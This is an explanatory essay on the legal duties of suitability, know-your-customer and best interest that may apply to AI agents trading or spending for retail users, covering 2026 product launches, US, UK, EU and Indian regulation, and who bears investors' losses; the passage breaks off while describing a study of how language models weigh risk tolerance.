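# Suitability duties for AI agents that act for retail users

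## AI agents with access to retail accounts

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools and accounts as well as answer questions. For example, an agent with a browser and a payment card can book a flight to Lisbon, while a chatbot would only list the options. During 2026, several large American companies began letting agents use retail users' brokerage accounts, payment cards and email. Retail users are people who use a product for personal purposes rather than as professional clients.

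A human adviser who manages a retail customer's savings owes that customer legal duties. It is much less clear who, if anyone, owes those duties when software picks the investment and places the order. Most of the law and cases come from finance, but the same question arises for any consumer agent that spends money, sends messages or signs agreements on its user's behalf.

### How agents got into retail accounts

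Before 2026, developers could give agents access to some brokerage accounts without the brokerages' approval, by scraping their apps or using unofficial programming interfaces. SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents* (2026) describes Robinhood as one of the first well-known consumer finance companies to approve third-party agents' access to brokerage accounts and credit lines.

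Two months earlier, on 31 March, the brokerage Public began offering Agents, a product it had built in-house, to "select members", with a waitlist for everyone else (Public, 2026). The customer describes a plan in ordinary language, answers the software's follow-up questions about timing and triggers, and switches the plan on. Public's examples vary widely in risk. One is routine cash management, moving any checking balance above $20,000 into an index portfolio. Another buys same-day options, contracts that can lose their whole value within hours, whenever a fund that tracks the S&P 500 drops more than 1% in the first half hour of trading.

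Robinhood (2026) launched two products on 27 May that let customers use AI agents from outside the company. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. For trading, the customer opens a separate account, and the agent can use only the money in it. The trading product started in beta with shares only; Robinhood said that options, crypto, futures and event contracts would come later. For spending, the agent gets a virtual credit card with a limit set by the customer, who also chooses whether to approve each purchase. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that customers would gain access "soon", but Robinhood's announcement dates both launches to 27 May.

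Coinbase, the crypto exchange, went further at launch by letting customers' agents trade both crypto and crypto derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows the price of a coin and which often magnify gains and losses. Its announcement is undated, but PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets Users Connect AI Agents to Trading Accounts* places it on Thursday 11 June. According to Coinbase, the agent can work inside an isolated portfolio or use the customer's main account. Agents could trade derivatives before limits on trade size and total spending were ready, as Coinbase said these would follow "soon". Coinbase also offers Coinbase Advisor, an AI tool in its app that gives recommendations and that it runs through a registered investment adviser. The same company therefore offers customers both a registered adviser's AI tool and a connection for whatever agent they already have.

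SoFi, a digital bank and broker, followed with its acquisition of Composer, which PYMNTS's *SoFi Ventures Into AI Investing With Composer Acquisition* dates to 23 June. Composer fits the definition of an agent only loosely, because its AI helps the customer write a strategy as fixed rules and test it on past prices, and the rules then run automatically. SoFi itself contrasts Composer with "agentic trading tools", in which an AI keeps making the trading decisions. In this respect, Public's Agents are closer to Composer than their name suggests, since Public says that they carry out the customer's strategy exactly as defined. The agents that customers connect to Robinhood or Coinbase can have much more discretion. One of Robinhood's examples is an agent that builds a portfolio around AI or semiconductors, watches for new companies and rebalances toward what it judges to be "the strongest opportunities".

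In September two much larger companies released general personal agents. Meta announced Muse on 8 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, where it opens a browser, fills out forms and negotiates for the user. It keeps working after the user closes the app, but checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. It pays with a one-time card number, so it never sees the real one. Meta's examples are travel bookings, bills and the sale of a car, and none involves investments.

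OpenAI followed with its Dots agents in *Introducing dots*, dated 29 September. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). At first, a Dot on a personal account required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. On 13 November, adult Pro subscribers in the United States began to get a payment wallet that lets their Dots make purchases, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026). The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*), and Plus subscribers in the United States can now approve purchases too (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

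User numbers are harder to establish than launch dates, and the best figure is Meta's. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. (The article puts the launch in August, which Meta's September announcement contradicts.) The figure doesn't show how many of them let the agent spend money. Public, Robinhood and Coinbase gave no user numbers in their launch announcements. SoFi mentions 14.7 million members, but that counts everyone who uses any SoFi product. These announcements don't show how much retail money agents now manage, but agents that can reach a person's email and card had a mass market within weeks.

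Companies also began offering agents to less technical users. Coinbase's setup in June involved a developer key and a command pasted into an agent, and the company described one of its two connection methods as suited to tech enthusiasts and the other to developers. These steps kept out most people who had never used an agent. Meta's Muse is free for most uses, and the company advertises that it needs "no technical experience". Robinhood promised that its next AI products would suit everyday investors as well as self-described experts.

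The agent provider is the company that offers the agent to the user. Public, Meta and OpenAI each provide the agent sold under their own name. A Robinhood customer may deal with three firms: the developer of the underlying model, the provider of the agent built on it, and the broker that holds the money. Robinhood disclaims any control or supervision of the agents its customers connect.

### Five levels of autonomy

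These products differ most in how much they leave to the user. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before the user must decide. A scale from research on agent design has five levels, each named after the user's remaining role. The table uses replacing a broken washing machine as its example.

| The user's role | How the work divides | The washing machine |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs each step and the agent helps when asked | The user asks for a list of machines under $700 that fit the gap, then does the rest |
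| Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together, handing tasks back and forth | The agent compares warranties while the user rings a shop about delivery |
| Consultant | The agent takes the lead and asks the user for preferences and knowledge | The agent runs the whole search and stops to ask whether quiet matters more than cheap |
| Approver | The agent prepares the action and needs the user's consent for it | The agent fills in the order and waits for the user to authorise payment |
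| Observer | The agent acts alone within limits while the user watches | The agent buys a machine for up to $700 and the user sees the receipt |

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), delivered in July to Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, uses the same five roles. The regulator had asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Mills expects people to move along this spectrum from doing tasks themselves to setting boundaries and overseeing results, though he expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous. His executive summary describes the middle role differently, with the AI comparing options and making a recommendation and the human deciding, so the "consultant" sounds like the AI. The difference has some legal interest because an AI that recommends an investment and leaves the decision to a person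 acts much like a human adviser, while an agent at the two highest levels does more than recommend.

Autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very able model can work as a tool that does one step at a time, and a weak one can run unattended, which is usually worse. Turning off purchase approvals on Robinhood's card changes the customer from an approver to an observer, even though the agent, the model behind it and the card stay the same. One product can also operate at several levels of autonomy. Muse, for example, may search for prices all night without asking anyone but still stop before it pays. It therefore makes more sense to assess autonomy for each kind of action, such as paying or sending, than for the agent as a whole.

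An agent's autonomy is a setting that users can change, and the companies behind these products have not all chosen the same default.

Mills reports that one in five adults in the United Kingdom is already open to AI making decisions for them, especially in debt advice, pensions and investments, where mistakes cost the most. About 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realise that the formal routes to compensation would not apply. Mills argues that as an agent takes on more, worries about accuracy give way to harder ones about consent, accountability and redress.

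### Why anyone would extend an adviser's duties

Human advisers are subject to three main regulatory duties. The know-your-customer duty requires an adviser to learn the facts needed to serve a customer. Identity checks against money laundering have the same name but are separate. The suitability duty requires a recommendation to fit the customer's finances, aims, experience and risk tolerance. The best-interest standard forbids a firm to put its own interests ahead of the customer's when making a recommendation.

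Suitability duties exist because the customer relies on someone who knows more and whose work is hard to check. Investment results are a poor check because luck affects them more than skill does for a very long time. Suppose an agent's choices cost its user 2 percentage points a year compared with a plain index fund, and the gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 points. After *T* years, the average gap has a standard error of 10/√*T* points. For the true gap to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for telling a pattern from noise, *T* has to reach 100 years. No customer can wait that long, and a reckless strategy may produce excellent returns in the meantime. The law regulates how human advisers reach a recommendation because the outcome is such weak evidence of its quality.

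This reasoning appears to apply to agents. A user who could not judge an adviser's portfolio cannot judge an agent's either, and the agent may trade far more often than anyone could review. An agent may also have extensive information about bond funds but none about the user's mortgage. A duty to ask users about their circumstances is meant to fill that gap, which a more capable model does not fill by itself.

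One argument against extending suitability duties to these agents is that carrying out a customer's instructions is not advice. A customer who tells a broker to buy ten shares of a named company, for example, is only placing an order. Public takes this view of its product, saying that customers create agents from their own instructions and bear sole responsibility for whether a strategy suits them. Another argument is cost. According to Mills, only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, and an agent with all of an adviser's obligations might cost as much as an adviser, putting it out of reach of the people it could help most.

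The first of these arguments is good when the instruction is precise. "Move whatever is above $20,000 into my index portfolio" leaves the agent almost nothing to decide, and a suitability duty would seem to add little beyond a check that the user meant it. The argument weakens as the instruction gets vaguer, because someone other than the user will make every decision it leaves open.

A user's instructions can be vague. Suppose a 62-year-old with $60,000 in savings puts $10,000 of it in an account run by an AI agent and types, "grow this, nothing crazy." The agent has no information about when the saver plans to retire, whether they have a pension, or whether the remaining $50,000 is already set aside for a new roof. A separate account of the kind Robinhood offers would prevent the agent from using that $50,000, but the $10,000 is still a sixth of the saver's savings. A bond fund would fit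 the instruction, and so would a broad share index, which can fall by a third in a bad year. An agent could also justify a basket of semiconductor companies because millions of people own them. The saver may have had only one of these in mind, or may never have thought about the difference.

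## When an adviser's duty applies to an agent

Whether anyone has a duty to provide the saver with a suitable investment depends on what the law counts as advice and who gave it. In the United States, two regulators shape the answer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates brokers and investment advisers, and it oversees FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator.

### What sets off the duty

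Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which replaced FINRA's suitability rule for retail customers in 2020, an American broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation. The regulation doesn't define "recommendation". Regulators ask whether a reasonable person would take a message as a "call to action", meaning one likely to lead an investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a firm tailors a message to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. In 2001, FINRA's predecessor said that an online tool for sorting shares by criteria the customer picks did not make a recommendation, but that a tool did if it took in the customer's age, finances and risk tolerance and returned specific securities to buy. A broker's own agent can do much the same as the second tool.

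At the highest autonomy level, the agent may buy shares without sending the saver any message. For human brokers, the law calls this kind of authority discretion, meaning the broker can decide and act for a customer without asking each time. Regulators treat a broker's discretionary trades as implied recommendations. FINRA requires the customer's written authority and the firm's written acceptance before a broker exercises discretion. In 2019 the SEC added that a broker with unlimited discretion over an account must generally also register as an investment adviser.

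The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation, according to *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a guide by the law firm Debevoise. SEC staff have long counted any economic benefit as compensation, so a monthly subscription may be enough even if none of it is labelled as a fee for advice. An adviser under the Act owes clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, even if it has not registered.

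The Act excludes publishers of genuine financial publications with a general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to Christopher Lowe, who kept selling investment newsletters after the SEC had revoked his firm's registration. Every subscriber received the same commentary, and the Court held that Lowe didn't need to register as long as his communications stayed impersonal. A chatbot that gives everyone the same overview of bond funds might claim this exclusion, but an agent that reads a person's balances and trades in their account would struggle to. In 2000 a federal appeals court rejected a similar defence from the sellers of Recurrence, a program that told its buyers when to trade currency futures. The sellers had told customers to follow its signals mechanically, and the court saw the signals as closer to instructions for a machine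 than to protected speech. That case arose under commodities law, but an agent goes further than Recurrence because it also places the order.

The European Union, whose rules Britain largely kept after leaving, sorts services into tiers:

- A firm that gives a personal recommendation, or manages a portfolio at its own discretion, must check suitability.
- A firm that only carries out orders in complex products, such as options, must check whether the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand them.
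- A firm that carries out orders in simpler products, such as listed shares, can skip both checks if the customer initiates the order and the firm warns that it isn't checking. This is execution-only service.

Copy trading, in which an account automatically repeats another person's trades, is a useful precedent. The EU's securities regulator concluded in 2012 that a firm is managing a portfolio if it executes trade signals automatically, without the client acting on each trade. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes the same view. By that reasoning, an agent whose user only observes resembles a portfolio manager, while one that asks for approval of each trade is more like an adviser making personal recommendations. A regulated firm running either kind of agent would have to check suitability.

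### The argument that the agent is the customer's own tool

Brokers that accept outside agents rely on an argument that they owe no suitability duty for what those agents do. It has four premises:

1. A broker owes the duty only for trades that it recommends or makes at its own discretion.
2. The customer chose, connected and instructed the agent, so its choices are not the broker's recommendations.
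3. An order from the agent is legally the customer's order, as if the customer had typed it.
4. The broker cannot inspect or control the agent, so it has no way to judge the agent's choices.

Robinhood's terms follow this argument closely. They treat the agent's investment decisions as the user's own and put all the risk of its trades on the user, according to lawyers at Husch Blackwell writing on LexBlog. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

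There is a good case for this position. Self-directed customers have always been free to buy a share because of a tip from a newsletter or a relative, and the broker that fills the order isn't responsible for the tip. In return, customers get low costs and a free choice. Contract law also gives some support. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a person's software can make binding contracts for that person, and its official commentary describes such software as a tool of whoever uses it. The agent is also hard to inspect, since it may run on the provider's servers or the customer's laptop, and the customer can switch to another model overnight.

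Making brokers responsible for every agent could also reduce customers' choice, because a broker might allow only its own agents. Mills argues that unclear liability will cause a related problem, because a regulated firm that can't tell who would bear a loss from a third-party agent will ask the customer to confirm every step.

Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker recommends an individual trade, a type of account or an investment strategy. An advertisement to the general public for agentic accounts probably isn't a recommendation, but a message urging a particular customer to open one, for example after a run of poor trades, might well be.

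Whether the customer really chose the agent depends on the product. A Robinhood customer who brings an agent from elsewhere clearly chose it. The argument that the customer chose the agent is weaker if a broker ranks agents, takes payment from their providers or supplies ready-made instructions, because American regulators have long held firms responsible for third-party material that they helped prepare or endorsed. The argument fails for Public, which built its own agents, so the company must rely on the separate claim that they only carry out the customer's instructions.

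The third premise shows that the trade binds the customer, but it doesn't show that nobody gave advice. Customers have long been able to let an outside adviser trade in their brokerage accounts. The adviser's orders bind the customer, and the broker generally doesn't have to judge whether they are suitable, but the adviser still owes the customer a fiduciary duty. If this comparison relieves the broker, that is because someone else holds the duty. With a connected agent, the obvious candidate is the agent provider.

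A broker may know nothing about how an agent reasons, but it sees every order. It can tell when an account is invested entirely in one industry or an agent is trading two hundred times a day, and it can impose caps that a user can't raise by changing a setting. According to Finder, Robinhood's support staff can also compare the instruction given with what the agent did. Brokers' inability to inspect an agent's reasoning is a good reason not to make them vouch for it, but a poor reason to exempt them from checking the agent's orders.

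The argument is fairly strong for a broker whose customer brings an outside agent, and much weaker for a broker that promotes or supplies one. The disclaimers add little, because American securities law voids any term in which a customer waives a firm's compliance with that law. A disclaimer can help to describe a relationship in which no duty arises, but it can't remove a duty that already exists.

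### Technology-neutral rules and unregistered developers

American regulators usually say that existing rules already cover AI. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its guidance for 2026, describes FINRA's rules as technologically neutral and applies them to generative AI as to any other tool a firm uses. Debevoise concludes that a broker whose staff take stock picks from ChatGPT must still show that each recommendation is in the customer's best interest, and can't blame the AI if it isn't.

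Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, took a similar position in May 2026. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he places AI in a long line of market technologies, including the telegraph and the ticker tape, and says it does not need an entirely new regulatory regime. He says that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of "the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC will not dictate which models they use.

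These statements work well when the firm provides the agent. If Public's software misreads a customer's plan, Public can't escape its obligations by blaming the software. The statements give much less guidance about an agent that the customer brings. FINRA addresses its discussion of agents to firms that are exploring or developing their own. Greg Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists trade execution agents among the types that FINRA's member firms have begun to explore, but adds that the post creates no new requirements or interpretations. elmerdata.ai (2026), a personal blog, points out in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* that Atkins's principle leaves it unclear who "deployed" the tool when the broker provides the account, another company provides the agent and the customer connects them.

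The developer might have duties of its own. Under American law, a broker is anyone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others. Debevoise warns that a company whose agent is designed to place other people's trades could fit that definition as well as the definition of an adviser. The lawyers on LexBlog consider both questions unsettled. They expect the SEC may decide who the adviser is case by case, through enforcement that could take years to litigate.

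The closest precedent is auto-trading, in which a third party sends orders directly to an investor's brokerage account. FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* (2025) warns that such services might make trades that don't fit the investor's goals, and that the investor could lose a lot before noticing. Registered services must put the client's interests first, a standard that unregistered ones may not meet. In 2006 a federal court in Vermont refused to dismiss the SEC's case against Terry's Tips, an options newsletter whose subscribers could have its trades placed in their accounts automatically. If a newsletter can become an adviser by trading for its readers, an agent that chooses trades for one user is probably an adviser too.

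In April 2026, SEC staff listed 12 conditions under which an interface for trading crypto assets that count as securities could operate without registering as a broker, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026). One condition is that the interface exercises no discretion. The staff gave no relief to providers that recommend investments or route orders. Alston & Bird's *When Is a Crypto Interface a Broker?* (2026) emphasises whether the user controls the terms of the transaction and whether the interface steers the user. An agent told to "grow this, nothing crazy" would fail both tests. The staff statement doesn't cover agents that trade ordinary shares, but it shows how the staff distinguish a tool from an intermediary.

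### The questions Congress sent to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent Atkins a letter asking him to explain how the law applies to these products. They asked 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). The law firm Orrick (2026) counts eight signatories, all from the House Financial Services Committee.

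Four of the questions concern who is responsible:

- Question 4 asks what obligations and liability AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors.
- Question 6 asks whether a customer's use of a third-party agent changes or removes any of the broker's obligations, including those on best interest, supervision and order handling.
- Question 7 asks when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer or investment adviser.
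- Question 8 asks whether agents, or the people who provide or control them, will have to act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts and take on fiduciary duties.

Question 6 addresses the argument that the agent is the customer's own tool. Part of the answer seems clear, because a broker's duties to keep records and handle orders properly don't depend on a recommendation. It is harder to say whether providing and promoting the connection can amount to a recommendation. Another question in the letter is whether the SEC gave any broker or developer formal approval, relief or guidance before launch. The answer would show whether the SEC had already accepted the brokers' view. A final question is whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

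elmerdata.ai found no public reply by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. The SEC may have answered the members privately, and it has no legal obligation to answer a letter of this kind at all. Its examiners will continue to check compliance with Regulation Best Interest. According to Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, they will look at recommendations to roll over savings or open particular types of account, and at how brokers weigh costs and alternatives. Those checks begin with a recommendation, which brokers say they don't make when a customer connects an outside agent.

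### Britain and India

In Britain, a firm needs FCA authorisation for particular activities, such as giving personal investment advice or arranging deals, whatever technology it uses. Mills thinks this approach is broadly sound but sees a gap around general-purpose AI tools. They can give highly personalised help without clearly carrying out a regulated activity, while authorised firms say the rules stop them from offering the same help. He recommended that the FCA review these tools within three to six months, including how the rules on advice apply to a conversation.

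In Mills's April 2026 survey of 5,026 British consumers, only 40% correctly said that they would have no formal route to recourse if something went wrong after they took financial advice from a general-purpose AI service. The rest either didn't know or believed that some protection existed. Among people who already use AI for their finances, 57% consider tools such as ChatGPT reliable for financial information or advice, about twice the share among all consumers.

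The FCA addressed agents directly on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), companies can't avoid authorisation by calling themselves technology providers. They have to look at what their agents do, since activities such as financial advice, payment services and credit broking may need permission. The FCA accepts that this can be difficult to judge when a language model draws on personal context. It also warns that some products may come to need authorisation as they gain new functions.

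Unlike the American statements, the FCA's page also deals with agents that customers bring to a regulated firm. Albu reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and what liability they would take on by doing so. This doesn't make the firm responsible for the agent's choices, but it does make it hard for a British broker to treat an agent's order the same as one the customer typed.

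The FCA plans an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms and technology providers but has set no date (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). In separate guidance, it suggests that consumers approve each transaction or set limits in advance, and find out what protection applies if something goes wrong (Business Quarter, 2026, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*). Consumers cannot easily find out what protection applies while companies themselves are unsure whether they need authorisation.

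India has gone further in making brokers responsible. In February 2025 its securities regulator issued rules for retail investors who trade through algorithms, including those supplied by outside companies. The broker is the principal and the algorithm's provider is its agent in the legal sense, meaning that the provider acts on the broker's behalf. Providers must register with the stock exchanges, and brokers must handle investors' complaints about algorithmic trading. If an algorithm's logic is hidden from its users, the provider must also register as a research analyst. This would probably apply to an AI agent built on a large language model, since users can't reproduce its decisions from disclosed rules.

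The Indian rules show that a regulator can stop brokers from treating outside software as solely the customer's responsibility. The drawback is that customers can't connect whatever software they like. The rules also focus on controlling orders and handling complaints, so they don't guarantee that a strategy suits the person using it.

### Who would compensate the saver

Suppose the saver's agent puts the whole $10,000 into five semiconductor companies, and their shares fall by 35%. The saver loses $3,500, and the Securities Investor Protection Corporation won't cover it. The corporation covers up to $500,000 in missing assets per customer when an American brokerage fails, but not bad advice or a fall in an investment's value, as Finder explains.

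The broker has the strongest defence if the saver brought the agent from elsewhere. It didn't recommend the shares and never accepted discretion over the account. In Britain or the EU, it could probably treat the orders as execution-only. Options would require more checks, because American brokers must approve an account for options trading and European ones must assess the customer's knowledge and experience.

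The agent provider looks much more like an adviser. It charges a subscription, and its software selected particular companies for one person and bought them. If many customers use the agent to trade, the provider has a weak case for arguing that it sells a general assistant that also books flights, and so isn't in the business of investment advice. SEC staff generally treat anyone who gives specific advice as being in that business, unless the advice is rare and isolated. The provider of a free agent has a better defence, because the Advisers Act covers only those who are compensated for advice.

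The model developer is further removed from the saver, as it may have sold access to its model without knowing that the saver existed. American courts also tend to reject negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses. A developer that also provides the agent, as OpenAI does with Dots, deals with the saver directly. The agent itself can't be sued, because AI systems have no legal personality.

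| How the law might treat the case | Who answers to the saver | How the saver might recover the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is the saver's own tool | Nobody, as far as suitability is concerned | A contract claim against the provider, subject to its terms |
| The broker recommended the strategy | The broker | FINRA arbitration |
| The provider is an investment adviser | The provider | A state-law claim for negligence or breach of fiduciary duty |
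| The provider is an authorised British firm | The provider | A complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service |
| The provider needed British authorisation but lacked it | The provider, and possibly the broker | A court claim to undo the agreement and recover losses |
| The provider acts for the broker, as in India | The broker | A complaint to the broker |

In the United States, the saver's best legal argument is against the agent provider, but the easiest procedure is against the broker. A customer can require a broker to arbitrate, and FINRA has a simplified process for claims of up to $50,000. An agent provider outside FINRA has no such obligation. Suing it under the Advisers Act wouldn't recover the $3,500, because the Supreme Court decided in 1979 that clients can use the Act to cancel the contract and get their fees back, but not to claim damages for investment losses. The saver would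 need a claim under state law, and a lawyer could easily cost more than the loss.

British law gives customers further remedies if the provider should have been authorised but was not. A customer can ask a court to undo an agreement with an unauthorised firm and to award compensation. In 2021 the Court of Appeal also allowed Russell Adams to undo an agreement with an authorised, execution-only pension provider because an unauthorised introducer had advised him to make it. A broker that accepts business through an unauthorised provider of an AI agent might face a similar claim, although no court appears to have applied the decision to AI.

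It is easier to prove that a trade departed from a clear instruction than that it was unsuitable. Finder reports that in February 2026 an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in crypto and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 by its own account. This was clearly a mistake, whatever the owner's risk tolerance. But proving a mistake doesn't settle who pays for it, and Robinhood's terms also put losses from an agent's errors on the customer.

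American law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if the cardholder authorised whoever used the card. Someone who gives an agent a card has given it at least some authority, so a bank could argue that even an absurd purchase was authorised. A low spending limit on the card may then protect the user more than the law does.

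## Know your customer and what an agent must learn

A spending limit caps what an agent can lose but doesn't help it choose well. To choose well, the agent needs facts about the user, such as a saver's plans for a new roof. The know-your-customer duty requires human advisers to learn such facts. The term "know your customer" also refers to identity checks, and banks have recently begun to discuss a similar check on software.

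### Identity checks, customer facts and agent checks

In finance, "KYC" usually means identity checks. A bank or broker collects and verifies a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number to keep out money launderers and people under sanctions. A 25-year-old day trader and a widow living on a small pension can both pass these checks without the firm learning how much either can afford to lose.

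FINRA's *2090. Know Your Customer* requires brokers to use reasonable diligence to learn the "essential facts" about every customer, when they open the account and for as long as they maintain it. Essential facts are those a broker needs to service the account effectively, follow any special instructions, understand who has authority to act for the customer and comply with the law. In its 2011 notice on the rule, FINRA added that the duty applies whether or not the broker makes a recommendation. A broker therefore still owes this duty when a customer connects an outside agent, even if the broker recommended nothing. The duty may not help the customer much, because a broker that only carries out orders needs few facts.

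"Know your agent" checks concern the software. In a December 2025 opinion piece, *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov argues that banks should verify who owns an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, whether its actions leave a trail and whether it meets regulatory and fiduciary standards. Damian Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, reports a similar list from a paper on payments that the FCA's head of innovation co-wrote. The list covers whom the agent acts for, what it may do, how its authority is documented, what records exist and who is liable. Much of this extends Rule 2090, which already requires brokers to establish the authority of each person acting for a customer. An AI agent is not a person, but a broker that must check a human representative's authority can hardly ignore that of a customer's software.

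These checks would confirm that an agent represents the saver and may trade with $10,000, but not that anyone has asked when the saver will retire.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) says that when a customer acts through another person, the firm must assess the customer's own finances and aims, but the representative's knowledge and experience. If regulators extended this rule to software, a capable model might pass the knowledge test on behalf of almost any user, and nobody would check whether the user could spot a bad order. The rule covers only human representatives, and that limit is probably right, because users' ability to supervise an agent needs its own assessment.

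### The customer profile

A broker that recommends something needs to know much more about the customer. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* lists nine items in a customer's investment profile: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance. Regulation Best Interest, its successor for retail customers, uses the same nine. Under Rule 2111, a broker must try to obtain each item unless it documents a specific reason for thinking that item is irrelevant.

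The EU's list covers household finances in more detail, including the source of the customer's income, their property and their regular commitments. It also includes education, profession and the products the customer has traded before. *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2022), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, adds marital status, children and job security. If a firm doesn't obtain the information it needs, the European Commission's regulation forbids it to recommend anything. An agent under that regulation would need the saver to answer some questions before it could act on "grow this, nothing crazy".

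The table merges the American and European lists and suggests how an agent might obtain each fact.

| Fact | What connected accounts may show | What the agent must ask | What can change by autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Date of birth | Usually nothing | Very little |
| Income and work | Salary deposits | How secure the job is and when the user plans to stop | Shorter hours, redundancy, retirement |
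| Savings and investments | Balances and holdings | Pensions, property and accounts elsewhere | A market fall, an inheritance |
| Debts and commitments | Mortgage, rent and loan payments | Private loans and support for relatives | A new loan or a higher mortgage rate |
| Tax status | Account types, perhaps a tax return in the user's email | Residence and past losses | A move abroad, a marriage |
| Family | Perhaps school fees or a joint account | Who depends on the money | A birth, a divorce, a death |
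| Purpose and time horizon | Very little | What the money is for and when the user needs it | Plans that move forward |
| Liquidity needs | Past bills, perhaps a builder's quote | Large bills the user expects | A leaking roof |
| Experience | Past trades and their size | Whether the user understood them | Very little |
| Risk tolerance | At best, what the user did in past market falls | How large a fall the user would accept | Mood, recent news |

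Account data show a user's transactions but often not the reasons for them. A monthly transfer of $900 could be rent, savings or payment for a parent's care home. Two hundred past options trades suggest an experienced investor, but a former spouse or a previous agent may have made them. An agent also sees only the accounts the user connected, so it can misjudge the user's wealth by missing a pension or debt held elsewhere.

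Wide access may also increase the provider's responsibility. Under the EU rules, a firm may rely on what customers tell it unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is clearly outdated, wrong or incomplete. If an agent has processed the roofer's quote in the saver's inbox, its provider would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known about the roof.

### Facts that change after the instruction

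A trade usually follows a human adviser's recommendation within days, but an agent with a standing instruction may trade months after receiving it. Suppose the saver tells the agent in April to put another $1,000 into a share fund whenever the market drops 5%. In August the saver's employer cuts their hours, and in September their roof starts to leak. When the market falls 5% in October, the agent buys exactly as instructed, relying on information about the saver's finances that is six months old.

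The rules on updating customer information were written for a slower pace than that of AI agents. FINRA declined to set a fixed period and tells brokers to check a customer's essential facts often enough to catch problems that a change in circumstances might cause. A separate SEC rule requires brokers to try to update certain account information every 36 months if they had to judge suitability for the account. EU firms that provide periodic suitability assessments must review their recommendations at least once a year.

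FINRA's answers to firms' questions about Rule 2111 contain a more useful principle for agents. FINRA did not require firms to update every customer's file when the rule took effect, but a broker must seek and consider the relevant facts when making a recommendation. Discretionary trades count as implied recommendations, so for an agent with discretion, the equivalent moment is the October purchase.

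An agent could keep its facts about a user current without a questionnaire before every trade. It could record the date and source of each fact, watch for signs of change such as a missing salary payment, and ask the user before acting on a fact that looks out of date. A roof leak might not show up in any account until the roofer's bill arrived, so the agent would still have to ask before large purchases. The same problem arises outside finance. For example, an agent told in March to buy a child's winter coat in October needs the child's size at the time of purchase.

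### Risk tolerance and capacity for loss

Risk tolerance is how much risk a person says they will accept, and capacity for loss is how much they can afford to lose. EU law treats them as separate conditions that an investment must meet, so the lower of the two sets the limit. FINRA likewise forbids brokers to recommend a purchase unless they have a reasonable basis to believe the customer can afford the commitment.

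The saver's attitude to risk doesn't depend on the cost of the roof, but the effect of a loss does. The $3,500 loss on semiconductor shares is about 6% of the saver's available money if the other $50,000 is free. If the roof will cost $45,000, only $15,000 was available, and the loss is 23% of it.

AI models give much more weight to stated attitude. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models, GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4, the profiles of 1,000 invented clients and a menu of 20 products ranging from savings accounts to crypto. They varied age, income, savings and debt almost independently to separate each fact's influence. They then fitted simpler statistical models to predict the AI models' portfolios from the clients' facts, and measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions.

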